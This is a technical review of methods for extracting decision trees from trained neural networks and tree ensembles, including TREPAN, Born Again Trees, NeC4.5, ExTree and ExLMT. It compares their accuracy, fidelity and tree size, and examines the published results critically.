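*Understanding Time-Series Networks*, the journal article on this experiment, describes the tree as equal to the network in predictive accuracy. This is reasonable, since the thesis figures differ by only one percentage point, or two trading days. With so few days, however, the accuracy comparisons are very uncertain. TREPAN was right on about 17 more days than C4.5, and even that difference was not significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.09$). Its lead over ID2-of-3+ was about three days. TREPAN's advantage in size is clearer, as its tree had five internal nodes and the directly learned trees had 78 or more.

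The tree was as accurate as the network, but its fidelity was only about 80%. It contradicted the network on about 43 of the 216 days, and the two were right about equally often on those days. Fidelity reached that level with the first node and barely rose afterwards. Craven argues that the disagreements were mostly unimportant, because many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny change turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall, and the tree was better at following the large predicted movements. He tested this by simulating trading on each model's predictions, with a small charge for every change of position. The tree's profits closely followed the network's, and the best directly learned tree earned about ten percentage points less. A single run of 216 days is weak evidence about profits, but the comparison suggests that the fidelity figure gave too much weight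 to predictions near zero.

In *X-TREPAN*, Karim and Zhou (2015) aimed to extend the algorithm to regression and to networks whose connections can skip layers. They also turned regression targets into classes, such as four bands of body fat from "toned" to "obese". Skipped layers should make no difference to a method that only queries the network, and the change they describe is to the file format the program uses to read a network. On body fat, X-TREPAN was 96.8% accurate, against 92.1% for a version of TREPAN with single-feature splits, a difference of three cases out of 63. On a second data set, about outages, the text reports 92% accuracy for X-TREPAN and 91% for C4.5, but the table of X-TREPAN's individual predictions works out to 85.3%, which would place it behind C4.5. Karim and Zhou compare accuracy and tree size but give no figures for fidelity.

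The other borrowed network controlled elevators. Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from rewards and penalties. Training covered 60,000 simulated hours in a ten-storey building with four cars, and the penalty grew with the square of each passenger's waiting time. Whenever a car approached a floor, the network estimated the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, and chose the action with the higher value. It outperformed the best hand-designed control rules. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours of downward traffic, recorded 16,623 situations with the action it chose in each, and gave these to TREPAN as training data.

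The extracted tree had four internal nodes and 14 feature references. At the root, the car continues if it is heading up to any floor from the second to the seventh, if other cars are close to the tenth floor, or if the car is at the highest floor where someone is waiting. On new situations from the same kind of traffic, the tree chose the same action as the network 89.4% of the time. When Craven added upward traffic, which had been absent from the training data, agreement was 90.8%, and with twice as much upward traffic it was 91.9%.

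As with the exchange rate, most disagreements were near-ties, where the network gave stopping and continuing almost the same value. When one action was clearly better, the tree nearly always agreed with the network. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", to mark the near-ties. He made all these comparisons in situations that arose while the network controlled the elevators. A tree that chose differently one time in ten would gradually lead the cars into other situations, and Craven did not measure how long passengers would wait with the tree in control.

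## Generating one labelled sample and running the learner unchanged, 1996 to 2004

TREPAN needs its own tree-growing program because it queries the network again at every node. A simpler procedure changes only the data and runs CART or C4.5 as it is. It generates a large sample once, uses the oracle to label every input, and gives the learner the result as an ordinary training set.

Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm (2021), in *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models*, give the procedure in a general form that covers most of the earlier versions:

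1. Train the oracle on the original examples.
2. Fit a generator, a model of how the inputs are distributed, to the same examples.
3. Draw a chosen number of new inputs from the generator, and query the oracle for the class of each.
4. Add the original examples to these query instances.
5. Run the tree learner once on the combined data.

The user still has to choose the generator and the number of query instances. The original examples can keep their true labels, take the oracle's labels instead, or be left out. The learner can prune as usual or stop at a maximum tree size. The early versions differed considerably in these choices, and not all of them used a network as the oracle.

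### Ensembles of trees and rules as oracles

*Born Again Trees*, a 1996 Berkeley technical report by Leo Breiman, who co-developed CART, and Nong Shang, described the procedure with an ensemble of trees as the oracle. Breiman had recently introduced bagging, which trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Each resample is as large as the original data but is drawn with replacement, so it contains about 63% of the original examples, some more than once. Bagging often lowers the error of decision trees considerably, but a person can't follow fifty trees at once, so Breiman and Shang wanted a single tree that represented the vote.

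Breiman and Shang made each new case by copying a real one and replacing each feature's value, with a fixed probability, with the value from another randomly chosen case. The ensemble classified the new cases, and CART grew a tree from them. This method keeps more of the data's structure than TREPAN's generator does. Suppose two yes/no features always agree and are each true half the time. TREPAN's generator makes them disagree in half of its cases. If Breiman and Shang's method replaces each value with probability 0.25, it keeps both original values 56% of the time, and the features disagree in only 22% of the new cases.

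Pedro Domingos used the same idea in *Knowledge Acquisition from Examples via Multiple Models* (1997). His method, CMM (Combined Multiple Models), applies bagging to C4.5RULES, Quinlan's program for converting a C4.5 tree into if-then rules and simplifying them. The oracle is therefore an ensemble of rule sets, and the final model is also a rule set. According to Arzamasov and colleagues, the generator draws inputs uniformly from the region that each rule in the ensemble covers, and draws more inputs for rules that cover more training examples. A neural network has no such rules, so applying CMM to one would require a different generator.

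In the companion paper *Why Does Bagging Work?*, Domingos explains why he relearned the ensemble instead of converting it exactly. An exact conversion would attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. With 25 trees of ten leaves each, this could give $10^{25}$ leaves. Most of them would be unnecessary, but finding the smallest equivalent tree is probably NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Running C4.5 on a large labelled sample gives an approximation. The resulting model is comparable in size to the one learned directly from the training data, because the same learner, with the same preference for simple models, produces both.

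Domingos tested this on 26 public data sets. Bagging beat the single rule set on 22 of them, and the relearned rule set also beat the single rule set on 18 of those 22. On average, the relearned sets kept 60% of bagging's reduction in error. They were more complex than the directly learned sets on every data set, typically two to six times as complex, counting all the conditions and conclusions in the rules. TREPAN closed a similar share of the gap in Craven's thesis, 62% on average, but it stopped at 31 internal nodes and Craven had picked problems on which networks did well. Domingos used a broader set of problems and let the rule sets grow.

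Domingos concluded that bagging works at least partly because C4.5 prefers simple models too strongly, and bagging in effect shifts it towards more complex ones. If an oracle is more accurate because it includes detail that C4.5 would normally leave out, a tree small enough to read will lose much of that advantage. His follow-up experiments are consistent with this. When he varied the amount of pruning and the size of the generated sample, error tended to fall as complexity rose. The abstract of the journal version (Domingos, 1998) presents this as a trade-off between error and complexity that users can control through the number of artificial examples.

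### Searching for prototypes, and relabelling the data

Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, used a network as the oracle and searched for inputs with a genetic algorithm instead of drawing them from an estimated distribution. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, scores each one using the network's output, and makes new candidates by combining and slightly changing the best. The search therefore moves towards inputs that the network assigns strongly to a class, which serve as prototypes. A second step selects a subset of the prototypes, according to Li and colleagues to filter out outliers. ID3 or C5.0, the successor to C4.5, then learns the tree from the prototypes alone.

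Strong examples are an odd choice for a tree learner, because they give little information about where the class changes. Suppose the network's prediction changes at age 50, but all the prototypes are younger than 30 or older than 75. Every threshold between 30 and 75 separates them perfectly. C4.5 would consider the midpoint, about 52, which is nearly right only because the two groups happen to be about equally far from 50. If the older group began at 90, the midpoint would be 60, and the tree would misclassify everyone between 50 and 60. Arzamasov and colleagues note that a later method, ALPA, instead generates inputs close to the boundary between classes.

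Krishnan and colleagues report that their method can extract several different trees from one network, and that the trees are highly accurate and comprehensible. According to Arzamasov and colleagues, however, the paper uses just two data sets, and the method improves accuracy over direct learning on only one of them.

Zhou and Jiang (2004), in *NeC4.5*, returned to ordinary sampling, with an ensemble of neural networks as the oracle. NeC4.5 replaces the label of every original training example with the ensemble's prediction, adds further examples labelled by the ensemble, and grows a C4.5 tree from both. Relabelling the originals can remove errors. Suppose 40 of 400 training labels are wrong, and the ensemble corrects 30 of them but changes 10 correct labels to wrong ones. Then 20 of the original labels are wrong instead of 40. A single network that fits its training data perfectly would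 correct nothing, because it returns the labels it was trained on. Bagging makes corrections more likely, because each network's resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. On average, that share of the votes on an example comes from networks that were not trained on it.

Zhou and Jiang conclude that NeC4.5's trees can generalise better than C4.5's. They judge the method by its accuracy, a choice Zhou (2004) defends in *Rule Extraction*. When the network misclassifies an input, an extracted model cannot both match the network and be correct. Several researchers had found that extracted rules were more accurate than the network, and Zhou points out that forcing such rules to 100% fidelity would make them less accurate. He therefore separates rule extraction *using* networks, which aims to produce an accurate and readable model, from rule extraction *for* networks, which aims to explain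 how a particular network behaves. In his view, fidelity is irrelevant to the first aim and accuracy is irrelevant to the second.

CMM keeps the original examples with their true labels, which makes sense if the aim is accuracy. If the aim is to represent the network faithfully, true labels that differ from the network's predictions are a problem, because the tree learner then gets contradictory labels for similar inputs. The choice hardly matters with enough query instances. Four hundred originals make up 0.4% of a sample of 100,000, and Arzamasov and colleagues got almost the same results when they left the originals out.

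### Why noise-free labels can make a tree larger

For a fixed number of examples, an oracle's error-free labels often give smaller trees than noisy labels do, at least before pruning, because the learner doesn't add branches to separate mislabelled examples from their neighbours. But people who have an oracle use it to label more examples, and a larger sample reveals more of the oracle's real detail, which can make the tree larger.

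Consider two features between 0 and 1, and a network that predicts "positive" whenever their sum exceeds 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, which single-feature splits can only approximate by a staircase. A tree that cuts the first feature into $k$ equal strips, and splits each strip once on the second feature, has $2k$ leaves. Within each strip, tree and network disagree on two small triangles with a combined area of $1/(4k^2)$. If inputs are spread evenly, the total disagreement is

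$$k \times \frac{1}{4k^2} = \frac{1}{4k} .$$

A fidelity of 99% therefore takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and 99.9% takes 250 strips and 500 leaves.

The learner keeps refining the staircase while sampled inputs fall in the triangles. With $N$ inputs, about $N/(4k^2)$ fall in the triangles of each strip, which drops to one when $k$ is about $\sqrt{N}/2$. So 10,000 inputs support roughly 100 leaves, with 99.5% fidelity, and a million support roughly 1,000, with 99.95%. If $p$ features all affect the boundary, the same rough argument implies that the number of leaves grows in proportion to $N^{(p-1)/p}$, which is close to linear when $p$ is large.

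Pruning does little to stop this, because it targets what Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2001) call chance properties of the training set, and the steps of the staircase are real. Suppose a node holds 1,000 query instances, 990 of one class and ten of another, and one further split isolates the ten. C4.5's pessimistic estimate is about 13 errors for the unsplit node and 2.7 for the two pure leaves together, so it keeps the split. With a tenth of the data, the node would hold 99 examples of one class and one of the other. C4.5 could not isolate that one example, because its default settings require at least two examples on each side of a split.

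CART's pruning has the same problem if the held-out examples come from the generated sample. The oracle labelled those examples too, so every split that really brings the tree closer to the oracle lowers the held-out error, and cross-validation favours a tree close to the full one. Choosing the subtree on held-out original examples with true labels would usually give a smaller tree, because a tiny gain in fidelity rarely improves accuracy measured on a few hundred cases.

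The factor of two to six that Domingos found and the fall in error as his rule sets grew both fit this account. However, part of the growth may be unrelated to the quality of the labels. Oates and Jensen (1997), in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, ran five pruning methods on 19 ordinary data sets and found that tree size often rose linearly with the number of training examples, even when accuracy did not improve significantly. Randomly discarding examples often gave a much smaller tree that was just as accurate. C4.5 therefore tends to produce a larger tree from a larger sample, regardless of how the sample was labelled.

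Oates and Jensen concluded that when a method shrinks trees by selecting examples, part of the shrinkage comes from having fewer examples. This applies to the prototypes of Krishnan and colleagues. A small tree learned from the prototypes is good evidence that selecting them helped only if a random subset of the same size gives a larger or less accurate tree.

### Testing the procedure with tree size held down

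If bigger trees explain the gains in accuracy, the gains should disappear when the extracted tree can be no larger than the direct one. Arzamasov and colleagues tested this with CART on 30 data sets with numerical features and two classes. They started with only 100 or 400 training examples, enlarged the training set to 100,000, and repeated each experiment on 25 random splits of the data. Their oracles were tree ensembles (random forests and boosted trees), so the results apply to networks only by analogy.

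They ran CART in three ways. The tree could grow almost freely in the first and have at most eight leaves in the second. In the third, cross-validation chose the number of leaves for the directly learned tree, from 2 to 128, and the extracted tree could have no more than that. With 400 training examples, almost every generator improved the freely grown tree. In the other two settings, many generators tended to produce a less accurate tree than direct learning did. These included uniform sampling, a version of Domingos's generator adapted to random forests, and a version of TREPAN's that draws each feature separately. The results differ partly because a freely grown CART tree overfits and is easy to improve on, and partly because some generators help only when the tree can have many leaves.

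Four generators passed the test, improving both accuracy and fidelity with almost the same number of leaves as direct learning. One of them extends TREPAN's kernel density estimation to all features jointly. It picks a real example and adds a little noise to each of its values, which preserves realistic combinations of values. The other three also stay close to real examples. SMOTE, for instance, places new points between an example and one of its near neighbours.

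With joint density estimation, the extracted trees closed 20% to 60% of the gap between the directly learned tree and the oracle. When the oracle was a random forest trained on 400 examples, and cross-validation set the size limit, the extracted tree was more accurate than the direct one in 479 of 750 runs, equally accurate in 64 and less accurate in 207. Domingos's explanation is therefore incomplete, because a tree of ordinary size can keep some of an ensemble's advantage. This is probably because CART chooses its few splits more reliably from 100,000 labelled inputs than from 400. But the extracted tree was less accurate in more than a quarter of the runs, which is a substantial risk for anyone who extracts a single tree from a single data set.

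Arzamasov and colleagues also set aside part of the test data, removed the labels and had the oracle label the inputs. Trees learned from these real inputs tended to be even more accurate than those from joint density estimation, although there were at most 10,000 examples in total instead of 100,000. A hospital with thousands of undiagnosed patient records may therefore have a better sample than any generator can produce.

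### What a fixed sample loses

However good the generator, the learner divides a fixed sample at every split, just as it divides ordinary training data. If $N$ inputs spread evenly over a complete tree of depth $d$, each leaf receives

$$\frac{N}{2^d} .$$

With 10,000 inputs, a leaf at depth 10 gets about ten. If all ten have the same class, the network could still assign up to 26% of the inputs that reach the leaf to other classes, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 inputs of the same class at the leaf, the limit would be 0.3%.

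Querying at each node, as TREPAN does, avoids the shortage, but one large sample needs fewer queries when the tree is balanced. The table compares the number of queries needed to have 1,000 instances in every leaf.

| Depth | Leaves | Inputs per leaf from a sample of 10,000 | One sample with 1,000 per leaf | Fresh queries, 1,000 at every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
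| 7 | 128 | 78 | 128,000 | 255,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,024,000 | 2,047,000 |

The single sample needs about half as many queries at every depth, because each input helps to choose every test on its path. A small network can label a million rows of a table quickly, and CART can learn from that many. Even 10,000 inputs put hundreds in each leaf of a readable 16-leaf tree. A large sample therefore easily fixes the shortage of inputs that Craven built TREPAN to overcome, provided the oracle is fast, the tree is shallow and the inputs spread fairly evenly over the leaves.

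The problem is harder to fix when an important region is rare. Suppose the network treats one patient in 10,000 differently because of an unusual combination of measurements. A sample of 100,000 contains about ten such patients, and collecting 1,000 takes about ten million draws. Per-node querying can generate 1,000 directly once the tree's splits reach that region, although the first splits still have to be chosen from samples in which these patients hardly appear. Getting the whole group wrong would lower overall fidelity by only 0.01 percentage points, but the error matters if the group is the reason for examining the network.

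An oracle that is slow or charges for each query also limits the sample size. A larger sample from a poor generator only gives the learner more of the wrong inputs, so some later methods for modern networks fit mixture models to the data or keep sampling until the choice of split is stable.

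## Querying at every node with CART and C4.5 splits, 1999 to 2007

TREPAN dealt with the shortage of examples deep in the tree, but many of its m-of-n splits were hard to read. Three later algorithms, ANN-DT, DecText and ExTree, also learn from a network's outputs but use single-feature splits, so their trees look like those of CART or C4.5.

### ANN-DT: query instances close to the data

In *ANN-DT*, Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws (1999) extended tree extraction to networks that predict numbers, whereas TREPAN learns only classes. ANN-DT grows a binary tree with a number at each leaf.

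ANN-DT interpolates its query instances from the training data instead of drawing each feature separately. According to Dancey, the new instances must lie near existing ones. The algorithm measures nearness by Euclidean distance, or by Gower's measure when some features are discrete. Gower's measure scores the difference in each feature from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For example, if two patients have the same sex, different blood groups, and ages 20 years apart in a range of 100, their distance is $(0 + 1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4$. Staying near the data was probably a good choice, since all the generators that later beat direct learning in experiments by Arzamasov and colleagues did so.

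The basic version chooses splits as CART does for regression. It picks the test that leaves the smallest weighted variance,

$$V = \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\,\text{Var}(S_i) ,$$

where $S$ is the set of instances at the node, the $S_i$ are the groups after the split, and Var is the variance of the network's output. Each leaf predicts the mean output of its instances, so the tree approximates a smooth curve by a series of flat steps. A second version first picks the feature with the most significant effect on the network's output, and uses the variance only to place the threshold.

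Dancey gives results for an artificial problem from the original study, with the target

$$y = \sin(4\pi\theta - \varphi) + 0.3x + 0.2e .$$

Here $\theta$ and $x$ lie between 0 and 1, $\varphi$ takes one of two values, and $e$ is random noise. A fourth feature has no effect. Variance is a poor splitting criterion on this problem because $\theta$ covers two full periods of the sine wave, so the wave averages zero whatever the value of $\varphi$. Splitting on $\varphi$ first therefore leaves two groups with the same mean and does not reduce the variance, even though $\varphi$ changes the output almost everywhere. A criterion that measures each feature's effect on the network can still pick $\varphi$.

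After training on 300 noisy points, the network explained 86.1% of the variance in a noise-free test set, and CART explained 32.9%. ANN-DT explained 77.6% with the variance criterion and 82.3% with the significance criterion, closing 84% and 93% of the gap in explained variance between CART and the network. These shares are unusually high, but the problem is also unusually hard for CART. Schmitz and colleagues report that ANN-DT compared favourably with CART in all three of their case studies, and that the significance criterion had clear benefits in some cases.

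### DecText: splits chosen for fidelity

Boz described DecText in a doctoral thesis in 2000 and then in a 2002 paper, *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, which has the same title as the paper by Krishnan and colleagues. Boz argues that m-of-n trees suit only m-of-n problems and may become very complex on ordinary problems with many features. TREPAN's long promoter trees partly support this, although Craven's single-feature trees were usually less faithful at the same number of nodes.

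DecText grows trees like those of C4.5. It discretises continuous features by cutting their ranges into intervals, and it prunes towards the simplest tree with the highest fidelity. Boz also proposed four criteria for choosing splits, all intended to raise fidelity.

Choosing splits only by immediate fidelity to the network can fail to identify the more useful test. Suppose the network assigns 400 of the 800 inputs at a node to each class. One test divides them into a group of 300 positive and 100 negative inputs and a group of 100 positive and 300 negative. Another produces a group of 200 positive and 400 negative inputs and a group of 200 positive and no negative. If the tree stopped there, it would agree with the network on 600 inputs with either test, so a criterion based only on immediate fidelity would rate them equally. The second test is more useful because it puts a quarter of the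 inputs in a group that needs no further splitting. Gini impurity reflects this difference, falling to 0.375 with the first test and 0.333 with the second.

### ExTree: C4.5 with an oracle

ExTree generates new inputs at every node within the path constraints, as Craven and Shavlik did in TREPAN. The first version, from 2004, created 100 new instances for each split. It chose tests by gain ratio, placed thresholds midway between adjacent values, and pruned the tree using a held-out third of the data. Dancey's thesis adds two more parts of TREPAN, using the network to relabel the original data and drawing numerical values from kernel density estimates. ExTree recalculates these estimates at every node, without TREPAN's statistical tests.

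The new instances also help place thresholds. Dancey gives an example in which the best threshold is 0.5. In the original data, the classes change between 0.4 and 0.8, so C4.5 takes the midpoint, 0.6. Extra instances narrow the interval to 0.45–0.6, which moves the midpoint to 0.525. The version of TREPAN in Craven's thesis takes candidate thresholds from the training examples alone, so it would have stayed at 0.6. With 100 evenly spread instances and one clean change of class, the midpoint would miss the true threshold by about 0.5% of the range on average.

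In Dancey's pseudocode, query instances also pass down to the child nodes, which TREPAN does not allow. If every node adds 100 instances and every split divides them in half, the root has 100, the nodes below it have 150, and nodes deep in the tree have nearly 200, plus any original examples. These samples are small compared with the 10,000 instances per node in Craven's thesis.

TREPAN stops at a maximum size, but ExTree keeps splitting until each leaf is pure or cannot be split, and then prunes the tree. In the thesis version, generated instances can enlarge the pruning set, which leaves more real examples for growing the tree. However, they also weaken pruning, as generated held-out examples do for CART.

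### Problems with a known answer

Dancey first tried ExTree on the Monk's problems, three artificial tasks about robots described by six discrete features. The test set contains all 432 possible robots.

In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. C4.5 learned from 124 examples and classified 76% of the test set correctly. It correctly split on jacket colour first, but with only 95 examples left for the other three branches, it then chose irrelevant features such as whether the robot was smiling. The network was 100% accurate, and so was the tree that ExTree extracted from it with 500 new instances per node. That tree is much longer than the rule it represents, with 13 internal nodes and 28 leaves.

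The second problem asks whether exactly two of the six features have their first value. No feature is informative by itself, and C4.5 was 65% accurate, below the 67% it would have achieved by always predicting the more common class. ExTree again matched a network that was 100% accurate. Greedy choices do less harm here because ExTree continues to split when no test looks useful, and it can add examples at each new node. However, the tree it needs is large. The rule requires 40 internal nodes with yes/no tests, and more with ExTree's splits, which make a branch for every value.

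These two results confirm that the algorithm works, but they provide little evidence about larger problems. There are only 432 possible robots, fewer than the 500 queries ExTree makes at the root alone, so a program could have queried the network on every one.

The third problem tests relabelling, because 5% of its training labels are wrong. A robot belongs to the class if it has a green jacket and holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. C4.5 misclassified 12 of the 432 robots. Exactly 12 robots have a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, so C4.5 must have learned only the second condition. Dancey writes that it learned only the first, but such a tree would misclassify 192 robots. The network classified every test case correctly despite the wrong training labels, and so did the extracted tree.

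For continuous features, Dancey used a sine-shaped boundary with 100 training points. The network was 97% accurate and C4.5 85%. When Dancey limited ExTree to the size of C4.5's tree, its better thresholds raised accuracy to 87%, closing 17% of the gap with the network. With 200 new instances and no size limit, ExTree reached 93% accuracy and 94% fidelity, closing 67% of the gap. Most of the improvement therefore came with the extra splits, which raised the number of internal nodes from four to ten.

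### Results on public data sets

The first published test of ExTree, in 2004, covered nine data sets. Averaging the rows of the results table gives accuracies of 83.49% for the network, 77.06% for C4.5 and 79.91% for ExTree, so ExTree closed about 44% of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network. The printed averages are 84.18%, 77.69% and 79.80%, which would reduce that share to 33%. ExTree was less accurate than C4.5 on the Eucalyptus data.

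The reported significance does not match the rows either. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between two methods by size and estimates how likely chance alone would be to favor one method this strongly. The published p-value is below 0.01, but a two-sided test on the nine rows gives about 0.055. The researchers may have tested other units, such as individual cross-validation rounds.

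The thesis repeats the comparison on twelve data sets, with ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation on each. There are as many new instances as original examples. Tree size here includes the leaves.

| Data set | Network | C4.5 | ExTree | ExTree fidelity | Share of gap closed | All nodes (C4.5 / ExTree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance-scale | 96.0% | 77.8% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 18% | 77.8 / 193.4 |
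| Sonar | 79.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 1% | 27.9 / 53.3 |
| Diabetes | 77.6% | 73.2% | 76.0% | 92.4% | 65% | 43.4 / 55.2 |
| Heart disease | 83.5% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% | 89% | 34.6 / 46.7 |
| Hepatitis | 85.8% | 77.0% | 82.8% | 92.8% | 66% | 20.1 / 22.5 |
| Housing | 88.9% | 83.1% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 14% | 38.0 / 93.1 |
| Labour contracts | 91.6% | 80.7% | 85.8% | 90.4% | 47% | 7.9 / 15.7 |
| Wine | 93.7% | 89.3% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 33% | 17.4 / 28.1 |
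| Grub damage | 46.0% | 36.0% | 42.4% | 79.3% | 64% | 56.7 / 31.9 |
| Zoo | 94.7% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 4% | 15.7 / 36.5 |
| Iris | 95.8% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 25% | 8.3 / 22.2 |
| Primary tumour | 44.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 70.8% | −2% | 89.9 / 136.2 |
| Average | 81.4% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 87.6% | 39% | 36.5 / 61.2 |

ExTree was more accurate than C4.5 on eleven of the twelve datasets and 0.06 points behind on the twelfth. This is firmer evidence than the 2004 table, and Dancey's signed-rank test gives $p = 0.0034$. Some individual figures are less certain. C4.5's reported tree size for Balance-scale is the same as its accuracy, 77.82, which looks like a copying error. For grub damage, the thesis elsewhere gives C4.5's accuracy as 39.4%, which would lower the share of the gap that ExTree closed from 64% to 45%. Like Craven, Dancey looked for networks that beat C4.5, so the results do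 not represent problems on which networks have no advantage.

### How much the queries contributed

Dancey measured the effect of relabelling alone by growing trees from the original inputs with the network's labels and no new instances. The averages over the twelve data sets are as follows.

| Training data | Accuracy | Fidelity | All nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, true labels (C4.5) | 74.7% | 80.5% | 36.5 |
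| Original data, network's labels | 76.5% | 86.3% | 32.4 |
| The same plus an equal number of new instances (ExTree) | 77.3% | 87.6% | 61.2 |

Relabelling alone produced about 70% of the gain in accuracy and 81% of the gain in fidelity, and made the trees slightly smaller. The new instances added 0.8 points of accuracy and almost doubled tree size. For many readers, the relabelled tree would be the better choice, and it requires only one query per training example.

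More queries rarely helped. Balance-scale was the exception, with accuracy rising steadily from 77.8% without new instances to 87.4% with four times the original number. On the other eleven data sets, average accuracy was 76.4% without new instances, 77.0% with an equal number, and 76.8% with four times as many. Fidelity fell on some of them. Dancey attributes this to the generator ignoring relationships between features, as Craven did for the telephone faults.

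A stronger oracle made no clear difference either. The trees Dancey extracted from groups of ten networks trained by bagging averaged 76.7%, compared with 77.3% for trees from single networks.

### Why Balance-scale is hard for single-feature splits

Each example in Balance-scale describes a weight and its distance from the pivot on each side of a scale. The class is left, right or balanced, depending on which side has the larger product of weight and distance. In the 2004 experiments, the network was 89.60% accurate and ExTree was 78.60% accurate. In the thesis, the gap was 15 points.

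Each of the four features takes five values, which gives 625 possible inputs. A single feature is a weak predictor of the outcome. Even with the heaviest weight on the left, the scale tips left only 70% of the time. Each side has 25 combinations of weight and distance, but these give only 14 different products. For example, a weight of 2 at distance 3 has the same effect as a weight of 3 at distance 2. Once a tree has put these weights in different branches, it can't merge the two cases, so it has to learn the effect of the right-hand side separately in each branch. ExTree's trees averaged 193 nodes, nearly one for every three possible inputs, and still disagreed with the network on 19% of the test cases.

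More queries can supply the examples that these repeated branches need, which is probably why querying helped so much on this problem. The tree still has to grow to match the network more closely, just as it needs more steps in the staircase to follow a diagonal boundary more closely. A tree that is both small and faithful to the network requires a different kind of split or leaf.

One alternative is the oblique split, which tests a weighted sum of several features and so can follow a diagonal boundary in a single node. *A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* (1999) derives such splits from the activation values inside a network and expresses them in terms of the original inputs. The resulting trees were smaller and more accurate than single-feature trees on a wide range of problems. The method needs the network's internal values, so it does not work on a model that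 only answers queries.

### Logistic models in the leaves

Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, kept the single-feature splits and changed the leaves. Their algorithm, ExLMT, extracts a logistic model tree, in which each leaf holds a logistic regression instead of a class. With two classes, the regression estimates the probability of one of them as

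$$P(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_px_p)}} .$$

The predicted class changes where the sum in the exponent is zero, along a straight line or flat surface that can lie at any angle. The splits can therefore divide the input space into a few regions, with each leaf providing a slanted boundary within its region.

Like ExTree, ExLMT relabels the data and generates new instances. It first fits a logistic model to all the data at the root using LogitBoost, which builds the model through a series of small corrections. After each split, every child node starts with a copy of its parent's model and adds corrections based on its own instances, so even a node with few instances starts with a model fitted to many more.

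In one artificial example, Dancey trained a network on 400 points from two regions with different diagonal boundaries. C4.5 approximated both boundaries with steps. ExLMT extracted a tree with one split and two logistic leaves. The boundary in one leaf was $y = 0.71x + 0.65$, and the true line was $y = 0.7x + 0.65$.

On the twelve data sets in the thesis, ExLMT averaged 80.1% accuracy and closed 81% of the gap between C4.5 and the network, about twice ExTree's share. Average fidelity rose from 87.6% to 93.3%, and average size fell from 61 nodes to 11. On Balance-scale, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 93.3% and size fell from 193 nodes to 18. On the labour and zoo data, the trees averaged fewer than two nodes, so most of them were a single logistic regression with no splits.

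Dancey and colleagues report that ExLMT's fidelity on the zoo and iris data was lower than C4.5's, and suggest that simple logistic regression may suit these data better than a tree. But the difference may not be real. The two fidelity figures in the thesis, 93.7% and 95.8%, are identical to ExLMT's accuracy on the same data sets, so someone may have copied them from the wrong column.

A larger uncertainty is where the improvement came from. Dancey and colleagues compared ExLMT with C4.5 and ExTree, but not with a logistic model tree learned directly from the original data, so some of the gain over C4.5 may come from the more flexible leaves rather than the network.

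The smaller trees are also harder to use than their node counts suggest. For the diabetes data, Dancey and colleagues print a C4.5 tree with 25 nodes and an ExLMT tree with seven. ExLMT splits first on whether blood glucose exceeds 139, and gives everyone above that level a single score:

$$15.49 - 0.13\,\text{pregnancies} - 0.08\,\text{glucose} + 0.04\,\text{pressure} - 0.02\,\text{skin} - 0.13\,\text{body mass} - 2.49\,\text{pedigree}.$$

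A positive score means no diabetes. The score is about −0.1, which narrowly predicts diabetes, for a woman with two pregnancies, a glucose level of 150, blood pressure of 70, a skin-fold thickness of 30, a body mass index of 33 and a family-history ("pedigree") value of 0.5. If her glucose level were 140, the score would be about 0.7 and the prediction would be no diabetes. Dancey and colleagues consider this formula at least as comprehensible as the 23-node subtree in C4.5's tree. The formula shows how strongly each measurement counts, but applying it takes six multiplications, while following a patient's path through an ordinary tree takes only a few comparisons. They did not test whether people understand the formula or the subtree better, and they accept that the answer is subjective.

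### Model trees for networks that predict numbers

The same idea works for regression. ANN-DT needs many flat steps to fit a sloping curve well. A model tree puts a linear regression in each leaf, so it approximates the curve with sloping pieces. Quinlan's M5 algorithm learns model trees from ordinary data, and Dancey's ExMT learns them from relabelled data and query instances.

M5 chooses the split that most reduces the standard deviation of the target values, which can be the wrong measure when the leaves contain linear models. For example, if the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as $x$ reaches 1, a split at 0.5 would let two lines fit the data perfectly. But M5 gives this split a score of zero, because the values on each side are spread as widely as they were before the split. Dancey therefore tested two versions. ExMT(a) keeps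 M5's criterion, and ExMT(b) chooses the split that leaves the smallest error around the regression lines, which requires fitting two regressions for every candidate threshold.

The table gives the root mean squared error, in the units of each target, so lower is better. Dancey used only data sets on which networks beat M5.

| Data set (examples) | Network | M5 | ExMT(a) | ExMT(b) | All nodes (M5 / ExMT(a) / ExMT(b)) |
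|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts (40) | 3.72 | 6.39 | 5.81 | 4.94 | 4.5 / 3.7 / 10.7 |
| Fish weight (158) | 52.51 | 57.31 | 65.65 | 50.19 | 4.1 / 3.9 / 20.1 |
| Mammals' sleep (62) | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.52 | 3.52 | 2.3 / 1.0 / 14.8 |
| Vineyard yield (52) | 2.56 | 3.82 | 2.62 | 2.54 | 2.3 / 5.7 / 15.3 |
| Computer speed (209) | 20.22 | 27.45 | 20.54 | 21.77 | 2.7 / 7.0 / 24.0 |

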